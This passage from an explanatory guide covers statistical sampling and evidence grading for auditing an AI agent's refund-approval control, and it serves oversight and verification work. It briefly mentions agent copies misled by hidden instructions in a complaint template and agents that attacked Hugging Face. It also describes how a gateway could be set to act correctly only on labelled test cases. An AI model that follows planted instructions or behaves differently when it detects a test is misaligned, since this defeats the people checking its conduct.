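If she finds no deviations in 59 items, she can be 95 per cent confident that the deviation rate is below 5 per cent. Factories use the same sample sizes to test products. Quality Digest gives 59, and Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* gives 299. *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial* (Scholz, 2007) explains a shortcut called the rule of three, which says that if a large sample has no deviations, the highest plausible rate is about 3 divided by the sample size.

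A sample can be clean even when deviations exist. If 1 per cent of the approvals were bad, 59 random items would still all be sound about 55 per cent of the time. Here, 95 per cent confidence means that if the true rate were 5 per cent or higher, a sample this clean would turn up at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is below 5 per cent.

Auditors use similar numbers. In a PCAOB example, 60 items with no deviations are enough when the tolerable rate, the highest deviation rate the auditor would accept, is 5 per cent. HUD OIG's table requires at least 65 items for the same rate and confidence. The PCAOB adds that two or more deviations in the 60 may be too many. Even one is too many by the usual tables, because McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, taken from an accountants' guide, puts the upper limit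 on the deviation rate at 7.7 per cent for one deviation in 60.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The list is complete, and every item on it has the same chance of selection.
- The reviewer fixes the sample size in advance. If she kept drawing until she had a clean run of 59, the result would mean little.
- She recognises a deviation when she sees one. If she would notice only 80 per cent of them, a clean sample of 59 rules out rates above about 6.2 per cent, not 5.
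- The draws are independent, so that one result doesn't affect the chance of the next.

The formula also assumes a very large population. A calculation that allows for there being only 610 approvals gives a slightly lower limit, 28 approvals or 4.6 per cent, so the simple formula is slightly conservative. When two separate statements are each made at 95 per cent confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong can be nearly 10 per cent. To have 95 per cent confidence in both together, the reviewer would need 72 items from each group.

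### When agent runs are related

Agents often fail together because copies of an agent share a model and instructions. They may also read the same documents or exchange messages, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. One complaint template with hidden instructions could mislead every copy that reads it.

This does no harm if the reviewer selects individual approvals at random from a complete list and draws conclusions only about that list. Even if all the bad approvals fell on one afternoon, each selection would have the same chance of finding one as if they were spread out.

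It matters if she saves time by picking whole days. Five days would give her about 61 large payouts, which looks like enough. But if a fault tends to affect a whole day's approvals, she has really tested five items:

```
(1 - p)^5 = 0.05     p = 45 per cent
```

She could rule out only a fault affecting more than about 45 per cent of days. The same problem arises if she picks whole customer sessions, or if someone runs the same test 59 times on the same agent and counts 59 results. A forecast also has this weakness, because all the quarter's approvals were made under that quarter's conditions. A new kind of attack in October could affect hundreds of refunds at once, and a random sample from September can't be used to set an upper limit on that number.

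### Testing every record by machine

A program can check all 1,130 approvals against the ledger and the approvers' limits in minutes. According to the FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, auditors commonly sample controls because testing every occurrence would be impractical. That reason is weaker when each occurrence leaves a record with fixed fields. Testing every record also removes sampling error.

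Testing every transaction doesn't remove errors in the records. The PCAOB warns that an auditor may apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss a misstatement, because the procedure was unsuitable or she failed to recognise the error. Suppose a fault made the gateway record 40 timed-out sessions as approvals. All 40 records would have valid signatures, permitted amounts and matching payouts, so the program would pass them. A person who compared 118 randomly chosen approvals with the employees' sign-in records would have about a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 40.

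The reviewer should therefore have the program test every record for whatever it can compute, and check a sample herself for anything that requires another source or judgement.

The reviewer also has to follow up on what the program flags. PCAOB amendments on technology-assisted analysis, published in the Federal Register (2024), specify what an auditor should consider when investigating items a test identifies. If the program flagged 200 approvals and the reviewer looked at only ten, she would be sampling again and should report the result as a sample.

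The program may be faulty, so she can test it on a copy of the data in which she has deleted some approvals, duplicated others and changed a few amounts. Abak lists 30 such cases for software that reconciles control records. One of them tests his rule that missing evidence alone can't produce a fail.

### The six unmatched payouts

By the reviewer's cutoff on 15 December, the retailer has found no earlier approval for any of the six unmatched payouts. None carries the reference the gateway attaches to an approved payment, so a longer log extract wouldn't explain them. Either the gateway forwarded them without holding them or they bypassed it.

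She reports all six whatever the sample shows, because she drew the sample from the approved payouts and it couldn't have included them. The tolerable rate of 5 per cent doesn't excuse them, even though six out of 1,136 is only about 0.5 per cent. That rate helps a reviewer judge items she hasn't seen, and she has seen these. The six also contradict the retailer's claim that there were no such payouts. HUD OIG likewise expects no exceptions in a sample and requires auditors to report any they find, though it doesn't require them to extend the test.

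The cause of a deviation can matter more than the number of deviations. Under the PCAOB's standard, the auditor considers whether each deviation was careless, deliberate or the result of a misunderstanding, and a deliberate act ordinarily calls for a wider inquiry. For example, if an employee used an old key to pay a friend, the reviewer would want to know what else that key could do.

The retailer may also say that the six were a one-off. The Australian standard-setter, AUASB, allows auditors to treat a deviation found in a sample as an anomaly only in "extremely rare" circumstances. The auditor needs a high degree of certainty that the deviation isn't typical, and must do further work to show that the rest of the population is unaffected. The reviewer could apply the same test here, and the retailer's assurance wouldn't meet it.

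One of the six payouts came before the change of model and five came after. Even if the model made no difference, five or more of the six would come after the change about 15 per cent of the time. She should therefore report the dates and look for a cause without blaming the second model.

### Four withheld records

In the first group, all 59 sampled approvals are sound. In the second, 55 are sound, but the retailer won't let the reviewer examine the other four. It says that those refunds settled legal disputes and that the files are confidential.

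The most she can do without seeing the four is to work out the result if all of them are sound and if all of them are deviations. The exact upper bound is the rate p at which a sample of 59 would contain that number of deviations or fewer exactly 5 per cent of the time. Scholz derives it from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of deviations:

```
Chance of i deviations in n items = C(n, i) × p^i × (1 - p)^(n - i)

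All four sound:       (1 - p)^59 = 0.05                     p = 4.95 per cent
All four deviations:  chances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 add up
                      to 0.05                               p = 14.8 per cent
```

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. At a rate of 14.85 per cent, the five chances in the second calculation are 0.0001, 0.0008, 0.0040, 0.0131 and 0.0320, which add up to 0.0500. The spreadsheet formulas BETAINV(0.95, 1, 59) and BETAINV(0.95, 5, 55) give the same bounds.

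| Treatment of the four records | Deviations in sample | Upper bound | Approvals affected, out of 610 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sound | 0 of 59 | 4.95 per cent | Up to about 30 |
| Left out of the sample | 0 of 55 | 5.3 per cent | Up to about 32 |
| All deviations | 4 of 59 | 14.8 per cent | Up to about 90 |

Withholding four records triples the highest deviation rate that the reviewer can't rule out and raises her best estimate from zero to 6.8 per cent (4 out of 59).

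The retailer might suggest leaving the four out because, as the middle row shows, this hardly changes the result. But leaving them out assumes that they are no more likely to be bad than the rest, and the retailer chose them after it knew which records the auditor had selected. Drawing four replacements has the same flaw. AUASB permits a replacement when the test doesn't apply to an item, for example if the list included a cancelled refund by mistake. When the test applies but she can't carry it out, AUASB requires her to count the item as a deviation, which is also the PCAOB's usual treatment. The PCAOB also expects her to consider why she couldn't examine it.

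The reviewer can count the four as deviations without accusing the retailer of anything. She can say that the files may be sound and still give them no credit. The retailer can improve the result by showing her the few fields she needs or letting her read the files on its premises.

Even one withheld record would raise the upper bound to 7.8 per cent, so a reviewer who expects some refusals should plan a larger sample. At 95 per cent confidence, the reviewer can rule out a 5 per cent deviation rate with 93 items if there is one deviation, or with 181 if there are four. The larger sample helps only if the retailer doesn't withhold more of it.

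### Controls that rarely act

The reviewer looked up the 70 denied requests in the ledger and found that the processor had paid none of them. This shows that the gateway can block a refund when an employee denies it.

Other controls may leave no such record. Suppose the gateway also has a rule against refunds to a card that the customer didn't use for the order, and the rule has blocked nothing all quarter. Perhaps nobody attempted such a refund, or perhaps an engineer switched the rule off in June. The log looks the same in both cases. A larger sample can't settle this, because there are no denials to sample.

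The reviewer can settle it with planted cases, which are requests made on purpose to see whether the control reacts. For the approval rule they might be:

| Planted request | Expected result | What a correct result shows |
|---|---|---|
| $501 that no employee has approved | The gateway holds it and the processor pays nothing | The hold works just above the threshold |
| $500 | The gateway forwards it | The gateway isn't holding everything |
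| $1,400, approved by an employee with a $1,000 limit | The gateway rejects the approval | The gateway enforces limits |
| $501 sent straight to the processor with an old key | The processor refuses it | That key no longer works |

The $501 request should go to a customer account that the reviewer controls, so that the retailer can recover the money if the hold fails. She checks the ledger while the request is still waiting for a decision. If an employee later approves it, the test of the hold is still valid, and she may also learn something about how that employee reviews requests.

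A correct result proves that the control stopped that request, by that route, at that time and with the software then running. It doesn't prove that the control worked the week before or would stop a different request. A single wrong result, such as an unapproved payout of $501, is enough to show that the rule can fail.

Repeating a test of a fixed rule adds little, since the gateway will normally treat the same $501 request the same way each time. Varying the amount, route and date is more useful, as is testing again after each change to the model or gateway. A monitor that uses a language model can give different answers to the same case, so repeated runs help estimate how often it misses one. That estimate applies only to cases like the ones the tester planted.

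Planted cases need a label in the evidence, or they will distort the counts. Ten of them would turn 1,200 large requests into 1,210 and might inflate the number of denials. But if the gateway or its staff can see the label beforehand, they may treat the test with special care, and a dishonest retailer could program the gateway to hold only labelled requests. The reviewer can solve both problems in three steps:

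1. Before testing, she writes a list of the planted cases, each with its own identifier, and gives a third party a commitment to the list.
2. She sends the requests with nothing to distinguish them from real ones. One senior person at the retailer and the processor's fraud team know that tests will take place, but not which requests they are.
3. Afterwards she opens the list, and the gateway adds a new record that names each planted request. The original records stay as they were, and her report gives the genuine and planted totals separately.

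In Abak's draft, an unchanged test case keeps its identifier and hash, while an altered one gets a new identifier and a note of the case it came from. If the reviewer changes $501 to $650, she should give the altered case a new identifier and note the original, so that nobody later compares the two as though they were the same test.

A dry run is a weaker test, in which the control evaluates a request but doesn't block it. *Producing Compliance Evidence for AI Agent Activity*, a guide from Arcjet, which sells controls for agents, describes recording a dry-run denial under its own mode, without changing the overall decision to a denial. A dry-run denial shows only that the rule recognised the request, so an organisation that counted it as an actual denial would be claiming a block that never happened.

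### Three grades of support

The reviewer now has several results of different strength, and a single "pass" or "fail" would hide the differences. Alongside that result, Abak's draft requires one of three grades for how well the evidence supports the claim:

- **Fully supported:** the evidence meets every condition that the claim requires under the stated rules. This still doesn't guarantee that the records are true.
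- **Conditionally supported:** the result stands, but the claim depends on something that nobody has verified, such as a list that only the retailer vouches for. The report must name each such condition.
- **Not supported:** the evidence doesn't support the claim, and nobody may present it as true.

The grade must appear wherever the result does. Otherwise the retailer could put "pass" on a sales page and leave the conditions in an appendix. An organisation also can't use the middle grade to excuse the absence of something that is mandatory under its own rules.

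Abak wrote the grades for instructions that restrain agents, but they also work for refunds:

| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Six large payouts had no approval through the gateway | Fully supported | The ledger came from the processor, and the six match nothing in the verified log |
| An approval record existed before each of the other 1,130 payouts | Fully supported | Each payment carries the hash of its approval record |
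| An authorised employee made the decision in at least 95 per cent of approvals with the first model | Conditionally supported | The sample was clean, but the sign-in records come from the retailer |
| The same, with the second model | Not supported | The upper bound is 14.8 per cent once the withheld records count as deviations |
| No large refund left the retailer by any other account | Not supported | The reviewer has only the ledger for one account |

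The first row shows that a finding that a control failed can be as well supported as a finding that it worked. The six payouts disprove the retailer's original claim that no large refund went out without approval.

### A model finding

The finding should be short enough for a customer to read. The working papers behind it should let another reviewer repeat the test. HUD OIG requires them to include the purpose of the test, the definition of an exception, the population, the unit sampled, the confidence level, the sample size and the results. The finding itself might read:

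> The evidence does not support the retailer's claim that from 1 July to 30 September 2026 its payment processor paid no refund above $500 unless an authorised employee had first approved it through the gateway. The processor's ledger, which I received directly, lists 1,136 refunds above $500 in that period, and I matched 1,130 of them to an earlier approval. Of the other six, one was paid before the change of model on 14 August and five after it, and the retailer had not explained them by 15 December 2026. The processor paid none of the 70 requests that employees denied. I also drew 59 approved refunds at random from each side of the change. I found no deviations in the earlier sample, which rules out a rate of 5 per cent or more at 95 per cent confidence, provided that the retailer's sign-in records are accurate. In the later sample, 55 were sound and the retailer withheld four as confidential.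 I counted those four as deviations, so the rate could be as high as 14.8 per cent. If all four were sound, the limit would be 4.95 per cent. This finding covers one account at one processor. I did not test refunds of $500 or less, large refunds split into small ones, store credit, or how carefully employees considered each request. The finding may not apply after any change to the model, its instructions or tools, the gateway rule or the payment keys.

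### When to decline to conclude

Some faults leave the reviewer unable to say whether the control worked. She should then decline to conclude on it and explain why. She should still report any deviations she found, because six unapproved payouts are a fact even if the rest of the evidence is unusable. Any of these faults should make her decline, unless the retailer can repair it or she can find the same evidence elsewhere:

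- Nobody outside the control's own log can say how many events it should have covered.
- The retailer chose the sample, or excluded items after seeing the results.
- The agent, or someone whose actions are under review, could alter the records without anyone noticing.
- The log's count or hash disagrees with the copy held outside the retailer, and nobody can explain the difference.
- Records are missing for part of the period, or don't show which version of the agent or rule was in use.
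- The conclusion would change depending on whether withheld items are sound, and the retailer insists that she count them as sound.
- Planted cases or dry runs are mixed with real events, and nobody can separate them.
- The control never acted during the period, and the retailer won't allow planted cases.
- The retailer won't let her publish the deviations or the limits of her work alongside her conclusion.
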